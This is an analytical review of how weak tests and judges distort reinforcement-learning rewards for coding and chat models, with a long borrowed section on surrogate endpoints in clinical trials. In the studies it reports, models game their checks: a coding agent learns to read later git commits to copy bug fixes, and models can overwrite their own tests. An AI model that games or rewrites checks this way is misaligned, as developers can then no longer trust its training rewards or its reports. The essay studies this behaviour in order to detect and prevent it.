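*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) used MBPP, the collection of short Python problems. Each problem has about three original tests, and the EvalPlus project has generated about 105 extra ones. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 of the problems for 400 steps, with five random seeds for each set of tests. The leaky arm rewarded programs for passing the original tests, and the hardened arm rewarded them for passing the extra tests instead. The two sets share no tests on 313 of 378 problems, but only 1.4% of the attempts that earned reward from the extra tests failed the original ones.

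Zhang then scored both arms on 292 other problems, using the extra tests for both. Before the data existed, Zhang had preregistered the main hypothesis, that the leaky arm would finish less than 1.5 points behind the hardened arm. This is a non-inferiority design, which drug trials use to show that one treatment is not much worse than another. The leaky arm finished 0.20 points behind, and the 95% upper bound on its deficit was 0.75 points, half the threshold.

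Rewards during training differed far more. In the leaky arm, 58.8% of attempts passed, compared with 50.4% in the hardened arm, a gap of 8.37 points. False positives account for the whole gap, because 50.0% of attempts in the leaky arm passed both sets of tests and another 8.8% passed only the original tests. A developer who compared the two runs by their training rewards would have picked the leaky one, even though it did no better on new problems.

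Some of the findings came from analyses that Zhang devised after seeing the data, so they carry less weight:

| Finding | Result | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit of the leaky arm on new problems | 0.20 points, upper bound 0.75 | Yes |
| Rank correlation between an audit before training and the false positives rewarded on each problem | 0.80 | Yes |
| False positives among passing attempts, on problems the audit flagged and on the rest | 45.9% and 2.1% | Yes |
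| Growth in false positives over 800 steps (two other models) | None detected | Yes |
| Extra training reward in the leaky arm | 8.37 points | No |
| False positives that were real errors | 47.6% (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%) | No |
| Deficit of the leaky arm on 47 new problems with weak original tests | 1.60 points | No |
| Problems where the untrained models already made the typical error at least as often | 9 of 11 | No |

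The 1.60-point deficit is particularly weak evidence. Five problems account for 60% of it, and when Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, the model trained on leaky tests did better on such problems than the one trained on hardened tests.

### Where the extra reward went

For the audit, Zhang drew a single round of 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and calculated the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. Problems with a high share were mostly the ones where false positives later earned reward. The same audit worked for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B (a correlation of 0.81) and Llama-3.2-1B (0.70). The false positives were concentrated enough that repairing the tests of 18 problems would have removed about half of them. But 16 samples can miss a weakness, and attempts made during training exposed false positives on 74 problems where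 the audit had found none.

In these figures, a false positive is any program that passes the original tests and fails the extra ones. The extra tests can be wrong, so Zhang classified all 2,821 false positives from the leaky arm, using written rules for each problem. One problem asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string. EvalPlus took the expected outputs from a reference solution with a bug, so 48 of the 102 extra tests have wrong expected outputs. For "Aaa", the expected output is 0, but the right answer is 1. A correct program for this problem could never earn reward in the hardened arm.

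As Zhang found more faults of this kind, the share of false positives that counted as real errors fell from 68.8% to 47.6%. At the final figure, about 7% of all passing attempts in the leaky arm were real errors. Hardening therefore removed fairly little misplaced reward and introduced some false negatives, so a small benefit is less surprising.

### Selection or learned exploitation

Zhang argues that training on weak tests in this case only rewarded mistakes the policy already made, and did not teach it new ways to pass without solving the problem.

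If the policy had been learning to exploit the tests, false positives should have made up a growing share of its passes. They made up 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. We would expect a constant share if training only made existing attempts more or less likely. The 800-step runs, with DeepSeek-Coder and Llama, showed no growth either. The DeepSeek result is stronger, because the Llama runs had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points.

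Zhang also sampled the untrained models on 11 problems that kept producing false positives. On nine of them (seven or ten by other ways of counting), the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among those of the trained policies. But Zhang had already attributed most of the failures on at least three of the 11 problems to faulty or ambiguous extra tests, so the comparison covers fewer real errors than it seems to. On one problem, all 55 wrong programs were different, which also suggests that the policies had not settled on a trick, since they would probably have repeated it.

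The policy had some opportunity to learn mistakes, because in 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false positive and the update favoured only wrong programs. But it had few chances to learn any particular mistake. Zhang's counts imply 16 attempts per step, in groups of eight, so each of the 250 problems came up only about three times in a 400-step run and about six times in an 800-step run. The evidence for selection is good for runs this small, but we can conclude little from it about training that returns to the same weak tests dozens of times.

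*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut that did become more common during training. The researchers were training a 9-billion-parameter coding agent, and the repositories in its sandboxes still contained the later commit that fixed each bug. At step 10, about 5% of attempts used git, the version control tool, to look at later commits. By step 200, 99% did, and the shortcut raised the average reward by 0.30. The researchers now delete this history before training.

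The agent was already looking at later commits at step 10, so training selected this behaviour too. But the git shortcut is exploitable because it works on almost every task, while the errors on MBPP are mostly specific to single problems. Whether a shortcut grows may therefore depend more on how many tasks it works on than on whether the untrained model already uses it.

### Coding agents on real repositories

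Liu and colleagues compared training on weak and strengthened tests using Qwen3.5-4B as an agent with up to 100 turns per task. To find weak tests, they had a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, write plausible but wrong patches for 17,861 tasks and run them through the scorer used in training. On 5,351 tasks, or 30%, a wrong patch earned full reward even though the reference fix was sound. For example, one test in the imaging library Pillow called a function that should invert a black-and-white image but did not check its output, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed.

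The larger model then strengthened the tests. Every new check had to follow from the issue or from the project's established public behaviour, so that the tests would not reject valid alternatives to the reference fix. The reference fix had to pass the new tests, and the unrepaired code had to fail them. Some changes were tiny. For example, one test seemed to check that a list had one entry, but a misplaced argument made it accept any non-empty list. The new version compared the exact contents. Both arms of the experiment used the same 4,889 tasks, one with the raw tests and the other with the strengthened ones.

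The researchers measured both policies on 483 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with four attempts at each. The policy trained on strengthened tests led at every checkpoint they compared. At step 200 it solved 59.1% of the problems, while the policy trained on raw tests never got above 55.5% through step 350. The order was reversed on the training tasks, where by step 250 the raw-test policy had passed all eight attempts in a group on 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 29.0% for the strengthened-test policy.

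This is good but limited evidence that weak tests can reduce an agent's real performance. Most comparisons in the paper rest on one run per setting, and the researchers consider differences below about 2 points normal variation between runs. The 3.6-point lead is larger than that, and luck alone is unlikely to put the same arm ahead at every checkpoint, but checkpoints from one run are not independent. The experiment also does not show which shortcuts, if any, the raw policy learned. After building the suites for the experiment, the researchers added a check that the new tests reject a known shortcut, but they have run it on only 20 tasks.

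In another pair of runs, Liu and colleagues filtered out bad tasks instead of repairing their tests. One policy trained on 7,500 tasks whose issue, tests and reference fix agreed. The other trained on 7,500 tasks from the same sources, most of which the larger model had rejected, usually because the tests were too weak, too strict or checked something else. The policy trained on filtered tasks was better at all five checkpoints. This time the better policy had also mastered more of its training tasks by step 250, 35.3% compared with 23.8%. The policy that mastered more of its training tasks was therefore the better one when the researchers filtered tasks, but the worse one when they strengthened tests.

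### More tests for competitive programming

In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added tests to competitive programming problems. They generated new inputs, kept those on which correct human solutions agreed, and dropped problems with high false positive rates. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 10,000 steps, about 30 passes through 1,000 problems. The model solved 43.5% of the held-out problems when trained with the original tests and 46.9% when trained with the added tests.

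This result does not isolate the effect of removing false positives. The added tests included both ordinary correctness tests and large inputs meant to separate fast programs from slow ones. The held-out score also used both kinds, so the policy may have learned to handle what such tests tend to contain.

Results on a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench, somewhat support that suspicion. A 32-billion-parameter model solved 56.4% of problems when trained on the original tests, 55.3% when trained with more correctness tests, and 55.2% when trained with both kinds of added tests. The drop is small, and Chambon and colleagues were mainly studying how to train models to write faster code, but added tests did not produce a better policy in every setting.

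### Why the results might differ

Zhang's result and that of Liu and colleagues may conflict less than they appear to. Zhang found that weak tests did little harm in absolute terms, but the policies improved by only about 2 points on new problems in either arm. With an upper bound of 0.75 points on the harm, weak tests could still have reduced the gain by more than a third. In *Arctic-SWE*, the untrained model solved 47.4% of the benchmark under slightly different sampling settings, so the strengthened arm had gained about 11.7 points by step 200. The raw arm was at least 3.6 points behind, or 31% of that gain. The same proportion of Zhang's gain would be about 0.6 points, which is within the bound. Zhang acknowledges that the experiment could not reliably detect gaps between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

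The agent runs in *Arctic-SWE* had fewer steps than Zhang's runs but used about four times as many attempts. Each of Zhang's 400-step runs used 6,400 attempts. At the usual batch size in *Arctic-SWE*, the agent had trained on 25,600 attempts by step 200.

Weak tests were also more common in the agent experiment. Liu and colleagues chose each of the 4,889 tasks because a wrong patch had passed its tests, whereas Zhang's audit flagged 77 of the 250 training problems (31%). In the full pool of agent tasks, the share with weak tests was similar, at 30%. If the benefit of strengthening tests is proportional to that share, repairing the weak tests in the full pool would gain roughly 1.1 points instead of 3.6. A single pair of runs could not distinguish a gain that small from chance. The published result is therefore not an estimate of the benefit for an ordinary mix of tasks.

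Task length and model size both differ between the two studies, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. A change to a real repository usually has more requirements than a ten-line function, which leaves more room for a partial fix that the tests accept. Zhang cites a study that found more pressure towards reward hacking on longer coding tasks. A larger model may also find more ways to pass the tests. In the agent study, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 65.7% in a run that included the strengthened tasks and 63.8% in one that didn't, but two other settings also differed between the runs, so the result is only a hint about the effect of model size.

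The quality of the new tests could also matter. Of the programs that passed Zhang's original tests but failed the extra ones, roughly half were actually correct, so training on the strengthened tests penalised some valid solutions. Liu and colleagues told their model to avoid tests that would reject valid fixes, but did not measure how often the finished tests did so.

Another possible cause is specific to the agent study, where a task leaves training permanently once all eight attempts in a group pass. With weak tests, this can remove tasks that the policy hasn't solved. By step 250, the raw arm had retired about 580 more tasks than the strengthened arm. Even with good tests, the policy can get worse at tasks after they are retired. Liu and colleagues measured a 4-billion-parameter policy's average reward on tasks retired during a run on the filtered set, and found that it fell from about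 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500.

However, early retirement is unlikely to explain the gap at step 200. Removing a task has no effect until the task would have come up again. At the batch sizes the paper describes, one pass through 4,889 tasks takes roughly 150 steps or more, so most of the first 200 steps would have been the same without retirement. Early retirement could still explain part of why the raw arm had not caught up by step 350.

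### Experiments that would decide

The easiest experiment needs no new training. If Liu and colleagues have kept the raw arm's attempts, they could run the strengthened tests on them and track the share of false positives on each task over time. A constant share would support selection, and a rising one would suggest that the agent was learning to exploit weak tests.

A third arm could separate the effect of early retirement from that of the reward. It would use the raw tests for reward but retire a task only when all eight attempts pass the strengthened tests. If this arm matched the fully strengthened arm, early retirement would explain the gap between the original two arms, while a result no better than the raw arm's would point to the reward. Each arm would need several seeds because the expected differences are only a few points.

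Separating the effects of model size and task length would require a larger experiment that trains a small and a large model on both short programs and repository tasks, with the same number of attempts and the same share of weak tests. The most informative condition would be the 4-billion-parameter model on MBPP with at least 25,600 attempts. If hardened tests gave that model a clear advantage, weak tests could do harm even without repository tasks or long interactions, and the small scale of Zhang's runs would be the most likely reason they showed so little effect.

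## Predicting the effect of the next training change

The better policy mastered fewer of its training tasks when Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests on their coding tasks, but more when they filtered the tasks instead. A developer about to change a training recipe needs to know which pattern to expect, and one past comparison isn't enough to predict that. Medical statisticians had the same problem with single trials. In the late 1990s they began to validate surrogates by meta-analysis, pooling many trials to see whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome.

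### A strong link among patients and a weak one among trials

Some breast cancer patients receive drugs before surgery. If pathologists then find no invasive cancer in the breast or nearby lymph nodes, the patient has had a pathological complete response. *Pathological complete response and long-term clinical benefit in breast cancer* (Cortazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) pooled 12 trials with 11,955 patients to find out whether this early sign could replace years of follow-up. Patients with a complete response relapsed or died at about half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.48), and their death rate was about a third as high (0.36).

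The researchers then compared treatments instead of patients. For each randomised comparison, they estimated how much the treatment raised the odds of a complete response and how much it lowered the rate of relapse or death. Effects on response explained only 3% of the variation in effects on relapse or death (95% confidence interval 0% to 25%), and 24% of the variation in effects on survival (0% to 70%). A treatment's response rate was therefore a poor guide to whether the treatment helped, even though response predicted individual patients' outcomes well. *Standardizing pCR/MPR Assessment in NSCLC After Neoadjuvant Therapy* describes a similar difference between patient-level and treatment-level prediction in lung cancer.

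*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* offers two explanations that don't depend on the biology of any one drug. Low-risk patients tend to do well on both measures whatever treatment they get, which creates a correlation among patients. Doctors also act on the surrogate. They may give more aggressive therapy after surgery to patients without a complete response, which can cancel out the advantage of the treatment that produced more complete responses.

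Easy tasks in training are much like low-risk patients. Attempts at easy tasks pass more often and are correct more often under any recipe. Passing and correctness therefore correlate across attempts, even if recipes that raise the pass rate have no effect on correctness.

Some surrogates do remain predictive across trials. In early HER2-positive breast cancer, treatment effects on the time until relapse or death explained 85% of the variation in treatment effects on survival, across eight trials with 21,480 patients. That analysis left out one outlying trial. Using this surrogate could halve a trial's length, since a fifth of patients relapse or die within about 6 years, but it takes about 13 years for a fifth to die.

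### The two-level model

The biostatisticians Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes published a model for such analyses in 1997, which Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships*, set out in detail. The lower level describes what each trial measured. Trial *i* has a true effect αᵢ on the surrogate and a true effect βᵢ on the outcome, and the investigators observe both with sampling error:

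observed effect on the surrogate = αᵢ + error

observed effect on the outcome = βᵢ + error

The upper level relates the true effects to each other across trials:

βᵢ = λ₀ + λ₁αᵢ + scatter, where the scatter has variance ψ²

For a good surrogate, λ₀ should be zero, so that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate has no effect on the outcome. The slope λ₁ should differ from zero, and ψ² should be zero or close to it, so that the effect on the surrogate determines the effect on the outcome.

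In 2000 Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proposed a related model in which the true effects on both endpoints vary randomly from trial to trial. Stijven and Gilbert (2026), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, call this meta-analytic approach the gold standard for evaluating surrogates. Its main summary is the trial-level R²:

R² = covariance(α, β)² / (variance of α × variance of β)

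An R² of 1 means effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome perfectly, and an R² of 0 means a straight-line prediction is useless. The 3% in the breast cancer analysis is an R² of 0.03.

The surrogate threshold effect, which Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse proposed in 2006, is the smallest effect on the surrogate that reliably predicts a benefit on the outcome. R² doesn't provide this minimum. If the effects on the surrogate and the outcome are only weakly related, the threshold can be higher than any drug could reach.

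Estimates of R² are often very uncertain, because even a large meta-analysis may include only a dozen trials. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11 trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The surrogate was whether a sensitive test could still find cancer cells after treatment. The estimated R² was 0.68, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.89. Regulators have set no official pass mark, so Ge and colleagues simulated a rule that one research group had used, which required an estimated R² above 0.8 and a lower confidence limit above 0.6, among other conditions. With 10 to 30 simulated trials, about a quarter of surrogates with a true R² of 0.65 passed, while only half to three-quarters of those with a true R² of 0.95 did.

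### Two kinds of validity that don't imply each other

Schultzberg treats each change to a language-model product as a trial. He proves that Prentice's criterion can hold within every trial even when effects on the surrogate don't help predict effects on the outcome, and that they can help when the criterion fails.

In the construction that satisfies Prentice's criterion, the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, but the strength and direction of the surrogate's influence vary between product changes. Each change raises the surrogate by either 1 or 2 units. It is equally likely to raise or lower the outcome by 1 unit, regardless of how much it raises the surrogate. Knowing the exact effect on the surrogate therefore doesn't help predict whether the outcome improved.

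With a pass/fail check, Prentice's criterion guarantees that correctness moves in the same direction as the pass rate, as long as passing attempts are more often correct than failing ones. But the sizes of the two changes can still be unrelated. Suppose no failing attempt is correct. One recipe raises the pass rate by 10 percentage points on tasks where 80% of passing attempts are correct, and another raises it by 40 points on tasks where 20% are. If those percentages stay constant in each run, both recipes raise correctness by 8 points.

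For the opposite case, Schultzberg gives every product change the same true effect on the surrogate as on the outcome, so the first effect perfectly predicts the second. He then adds separate random noise to each individual's surrogate and outcome. An individual's surrogate reading is now only a rough measure of what the treatment did, so knowing who received the treatment still helps predict the outcome, and Prentice's criterion fails.

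In training, for example, the check with fixed error rates violates Prentice's criterion, but the trial-level R² is 1 if Youden's J is positive and the same in every run.

### Noise makes a good surrogate look bad

A developer can only estimate the true effects from a limited number of tasks and users. Schultzberg illustrates the consequences with an imaginary customer-support agent. The surrogate is the change in the agent's score on an offline evaluation, and the outcome is the change in the share of customers whose problems it resolves.

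The true effects on the evaluation score have a variance of 4 across product changes, and measurement error adds 1, so 4/5 or 0.8 of the observed variance is real. For the outcome, the true variance and the error variance are both 0.09, so half is real. If the true R² is 0.6, the R² of the observed effects is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A developer who ignored the noise would conclude that the evaluation explains 24% of the variation in outcomes, when it explains 60%. The developer can correct for this by subtracting the known error variances before calculating R². In one of Schultzberg's simulations, with 200 past changes and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate for a true R² of 0.5 averaged 0.13. The corrected estimate averaged 0.53, although individual corrected estimates were typically off by about 0.17.

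The correction assumes that the errors in the two measurements are independent. They might be correlated if a team calculated both measurements from the same user sessions. When Schultzberg set the correlation between them to 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 came out as 0.98. The result can also be wrong if the record of past changes includes only those that passed an earlier screen. In one example, this made a true R² of 0.6 appear to be 1.

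### Ship, test or stop

The purpose of estimating this relationship is to decide what to do with the next change. Suppose the offline evaluation shows a gain of *x*. If the true effects and the errors follow normal distributions, the expected effect on the outcome is

m(x) = average effect on the outcome + slope × (x − average effect on the score)

The slope is the covariance of the true effects divided by the variance of the measured score effects, which includes measurement error. The actual effect varies around m(x) with a known standard deviation. The developer ships the change without a live test if the probability that it helps is at least 90%, stops it if that probability is at most 10%, and runs a live test otherwise.

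For the support agent, a 1-point gain in the score predicts a gain of about 0.09 points in resolved problems, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Under the rule, a change ships if its score rises by at least 2.94 points, a threshold Schultzberg calls the surrogate threshold effect, and is stopped if its score falls by at least 3.02. Only 14% of changes ship this way and 6% are stopped, so the other 80% still need a live test even though R² is 0.6. The share that can skip the test rises to 43% at an R² of 0.9, where the shipping threshold falls to 1.85 points, and drops to 3% at an R² of 0.3.

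Schultzberg also tried the rule on real data from Upworthy, a media company that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. For 183 of these tests, GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline conveyed what the article contained, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise should have reduced R² by only about a third, but even after correction R² was 0.023. To justify shipping a headline without a test, its rating would have had to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes needed a live test under the rule.

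This example illustrates well that the rule defaults to testing when the evidence is weak. It provides little evidence about whether evaluations usually predict outcomes, because clarity and clicks are different goals, and a headline that withholds the point may well attract more clicks.

### A training run as one trial

To apply the method to reinforcement learning, we can treat each change to the training recipe as a trial. The developer trains one policy with the old recipe and one with the new, starting from the same model, and runs both on the same tasks. Each trial gives two numbers, the difference in pass rates (the effect on the surrogate) and the difference in audited correctness (the effect on the true endpoint).

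Suppose past changes raised the pass rate by an average of 1 point, with a standard deviation of 4, and raised correctness by an average of 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose also that the pass-rate difference has a standard error of 1 point. By Schultzberg's formula, for the developer to be 90% sure that a new recipe improves correctness, the pass rate would need to rise by 2.1 points if R² is 0.9, 4.3 points if it is 0.6 and 7.5 points if it is 0.3. If R² is 0.03, as in the breast cancer trials, the pass rate would need to rise by 26 points.

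Estimating R² is harder than applying it because it takes many audit labels. If each audit labels 400 attempts from each policy, and about half are correct, the difference in correctness has a standard error of 3.5 points. That is larger than the typical true effect in this example, and only 24% of the variance in measured correctness effects would come from true effects rather than sampling error. Raising that share to 80% would require about 5,000 independent labels per policy, or somewhat fewer if the auditor compares both policies on the same tasks.

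More labels can't remove the variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues considered differences of up to about 2 points normal between runs of the same recipe, so a developer needs to repeat the run with different random seeds to estimate this part of the error.

The developer should also calculate the pass rate and audit correctness on separate samples of attempts. Otherwise a lucky sample would raise both numbers and make the relationship between them look stronger than it is. The audits also have to include recipes that lowered the pass rate, not only the promising ones.

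The experiments published so far differ in models, tasks and checks, and they provide only a few usable pairs of changes in pass rate and real correctness. A developer who wants a trial-level R² would therefore mostly have to use data from the laboratory's own training runs. Unlike drug trials, these can be small enough for one laboratory to run dozens.

### What counts as one class of changes

The relationship between past effects is useful only if the next change resembles the past ones. Stijven and Gilbert make this explicit by treating the trials in a meta-analysis as a random sample from a population of possible trials. A surrogate validated on COVID-19 vaccine trials from 2020 and 2021 may be suitable for further trials of that kind, but not for trials of vaccines with a different mechanism or against different variants.

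*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that effects on progression-free survival explained 98% of the variation in effects on overall survival in ten colorectal cancer trials from a time when patients had few options once their tumours grew. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the share was 46%. By then patients had more active treatments to move on to, which can make the first treatment's effect on overall survival harder to detect. A change to one stage of a model's training may similarly matter less if later stages alter the same behaviour.

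The relationship may also depend on the type of drug. Papanikos and colleagues compared three classes of colorectal cancer treatment. The slope between effects on progression-free and overall survival was 0.32 for chemotherapy and 0.48 for drugs that block blood vessel growth, both clearly above zero. For drugs that target EGFR, a growth-factor receptor, the slope was 0.13, with an interval from −0.54 to 1.03. That interval includes the other two slopes, so nine trials were too few to show whether the relationship differs for these drugs or was only poorly measured.

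Pooling different classes of training change can create a correlation that exists in none of them. Suppose a laboratory pools small learning-rate adjustments with changes that train on ten times as many tasks. The larger training sets raise both passes and correctness a lot, while the adjustments barely move either. Across all changes, the effects on passes and correctness correlate strongly, even if the pass rate doesn't help predict which adjustment is better. Schultzberg constructs a case in which R² is zero in each of two classes and 0.81 when they are pooled.

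In training, a reasonable class would keep the starting model, the tasks, the check and the length of training fixed, and vary one kind of setting, such as the learning rate or the number of attempts per task. The developer should define the class before looking at the results. Three kinds of change are especially likely to need a class of their own:

- **A new check.** The pass rate then measures something different before and after the change. Zhang's policies, for example, earned more reward from weak tests without doing better on new problems. Scoring both policies with one fixed check removes this difference in measurement, but a policy may still have learned to exploit the check it trained on.
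- **A new mix of tasks.** Precision varies from task to task, so the same rise in passes can mean a different gain in correctness.
- **A longer run.** In the logic-puzzle experiment by Helff and colleagues, scores on the weak and the strict check diverged only after about step 250, so a relationship estimated from runs of 200 steps would have been badly wrong for a run of 500.

Schultzberg suggests testing whether the slope is the same in each candidate class, and whether the fitted relationship predicts changes that the developer left out of the estimate. Both tests can miss a hidden subgroup. In a simulation where one change in five came from a group with a much weaker relationship, 26% of the changes shipped under the rule did no good, although the rule was supposed to limit this share to 10%.

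Neither test can validate a recipe that works in a new way, just as past trials could not validate a drug with a new mechanism. If a new recipe lets the policy find a trigger that no earlier policy produced, the old runs don't show how the check will respond to it. A developer who stops auditing recipes with large pass-rate gains would also have no way to notice that those gains no longer predicted real correctness.

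### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

Developers often choose a judge by how well its verdicts on a fixed set of answers agree with those of people or stronger models. This agreement is evidence about individual outputs, but whether it also predicts the result of a training run is a separate question. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using 12 language-model judges selected from 52 candidates. They trained Qwen3 policies on medical, legal and financial questions, with the judge marking each answer against a rubric.

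Three leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) served as references. The researchers measured how well each judge agreed with them before training, and used the same three models to score the trained policies. Agreement is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when two sets of verdicts match. The results for seven of the judges on hard medical questions were:

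| Judge used in training | Agreement (F1) | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Training with the highest-agreement judge produced one of the two best 8B policies, and training with the lowest-agreement judge produced one of the worst. Between these extremes, agreement did not reliably predict how the policies ranked. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had the same agreement score, but one produced a policy as good as the best judge's, while the other left the policy worse than before training.

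Across all 12 judges, agreement explains only about 7% of the variation in the 8B policies' scores, but without the Qwen3 8B judge it explains about 67%. Agreement predicted scores fairly well among judges that worked, but it did not predict the worst failure, which the researchers could not explain. Qwen3 8B was grading a copy of itself when it trained the 8B policy, but the 4B and 1.7B policies it trained also ended up below their starting scores.

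The failure with LFM2 24B depended on the policy. The 8B policy still improved on hard medical questions, but the 1.7B policy's answers shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. The 1.7B policy, the smallest, was also harder to improve in general. On a mix of hard and easier medical questions, only three of the 11 judges with results raised its score above the starting 0.29.

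On financial questions, policies trained with six of the eight judges scored 0.45 or 0.46, although those judges' agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.80. GPT oss 120B had the third-highest agreement, but the policy trained with it scored only 0.38, and by the end of training 96% of that policy's answers hit the length limit. On legal questions, the policies trained with the seven judges scored between 0.37 and 0.43, and the one trained with GPT oss 120B scored lowest.

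Plesner and colleagues emphasise the savings from using Gemma 4 26B as a judge, which costs about 45 cents per 1,000 medical tasks, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6. Policies trained with Gemma scored on average 1 point lower than those trained with the best judge in each comparison. But the researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, and they never trained a policy with any of the expensive reference judges. The study therefore supports trying cheap judges, but it doesn't show that an expensive one would have done no better.

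The researchers also had no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so small differences between judges may be due to chance. They measured agreement on answers to only 20 to 40 tasks per domain, and those answers did not come from the policies later trained using the judges.

The most serious limitation is that the references are language models. Two human experts found no errors in 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts, but the three references were unanimous on only 81.5% of the criteria in a larger sample. If a judge shares a blind spot with the references, it will appear more accurate than it is. A policy that learns to exploit the blind spot will also get a high final score, and the results would not reveal the error.

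## How to confirm a check while training on it

A judge can share a blind spot with the models that evaluate the policy it is used to train. To detect it, a developer needs a measure of correctness that depends on neither the judge nor those models. Before training, the developer chooses this measure and decides which results will stop the run. During the run, the developer applies it to random samples of the policy's attempts.

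### An outcome hidden from the policy and the check

*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a "sealed endpoint", an outcome that depends on material neither the agent nor the judge has seen. The agents, three open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, wrote regression tests for 158 bugs in seven Python projects. A regression test should fail while the bug is present and pass once it is fixed. The agents could read the bug report and the unfixed code but not the fix.

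The visible check required the new test to run and fail on the unfixed code, and 722 of 1,255 attempts passed it. The researchers then ran each of those 722 tests three more times. The test had to pass with the real fix, give the same result when they repeated that run, and still fail after an unrelated change to the code. Only 208 (28.8%) met all three conditions. Nearly all the others still failed with the real fix, so they were failing for a reason the fix did not address.

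The visible check's precision was 28.8% for these agents. Stronger models might do better, and two projects supplied 91% of the successful tests. No policy trained on this check, so the study doesn't show how precision would change during training.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models to combine given numbers to reach a target. The models could overwrite their own tests. As a sealed outcome, the researchers separately checked whether each answer solved the original puzzle, and never used the result in training.

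An outcome stays sealed only if nobody optimises for it. A developer who uses it to pick the best checkpoint or adjust the reward is indirectly training on it and needs a different outcome for the final evaluation.

The auditor should also not know the check's result. Yan and colleagues had a language model rate the quality of each agent's work and measured how often it rated a successful attempt above an unsuccessful one. Telling the model the visible check's result raised this rate from 73% to 83%, but most of the improvement came from repeating a result the developer already had. An auditor who receives only passing attempts also knows the result, so the sample should include some failing ones.

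### How many passes to audit

To estimate precision *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, the auditor needs a random sample of about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

passes. For a precision near 90% and a margin of 3 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 385.

Detecting a change in precision between two audits takes more passes than measuring precision once. If precision falls from 90% to 85%, two audits of 385 passes each would detect the change only slightly more than half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, each audit needs about 680 passes. Several passes on the same task also provide less information than passes on different tasks, because they tend to share the same mistake.

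Random audits can miss rare tricks. A sample of 385 passes has a 98% chance of including a trick that appears in 1% of passes, but only a 32% chance if it appears in 0.1%. Audits therefore need to be frequent enough to catch a trick as it spreads. For example, the git shortcut in *Arctic-SWE* spread to almost every attempt within 200 steps. Auditing every 50 steps of a 500-step run would take ten audits, or 3,850 labels at 385 per audit.

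If a person needed ten minutes per label, this would take about 640 hours. Models are far cheaper. Rajan spent $2.51 auditing 400 rewarded attempts from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces, using models to write the test inputs and review the differences. A developer could have a model label the full sample and people label a random part of it to measure the model's errors.

### A stopping rule set in advance

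A stopping rule should use estimated correctness rather than precision alone, because correctness can rise while precision falls if the pass rate grows enough to make up for it. The estimate should include any correct attempts that fail the check. The rule should also account for the number of audits. If each of ten independent audits has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The developer could require stronger evidence at each audit or two bad results in a row.

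Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, propose a staged protocol for judges that score the safety of chat responses. They trained two chat models using Jev, a commercial judge that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. The reward for answering a harmful prompt was 1 minus that probability. Their main concern was harmful responses that Jev passes with high confidence, since a system that sends only uncertain cases to a stronger judge would never look at them again. The protocol has four stages:

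1. Before training, fix the judge's question and the confidence threshold. The threshold is the lowest at which confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled examples.
2. Test the judge on responses that people have labelled. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one.
3. During training, use two other judges to estimate how many responses to harmful prompts are harmful but confidently passed. Compare the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299. The reward passes if the 95% interval for the change lies entirely below zero and fails if it lies entirely above.
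4. If the interval includes zero, or the second judge finds a significant increase, have people label a sample from the end of training.

With the probability as the reward, the rate of harmful responses that the check confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, according to the main reference judge. In seven of them, the fall was large enough to count as a pass. In one run, the rate fell from 1.48% of responses to 0.54%. In most runs, though, these responses made up a growing share of the remaining harmful ones, because training removed the others faster. Pure reweighting raises the false positive rate for the same reason, so relying on the share alone would have caused a false alarm.

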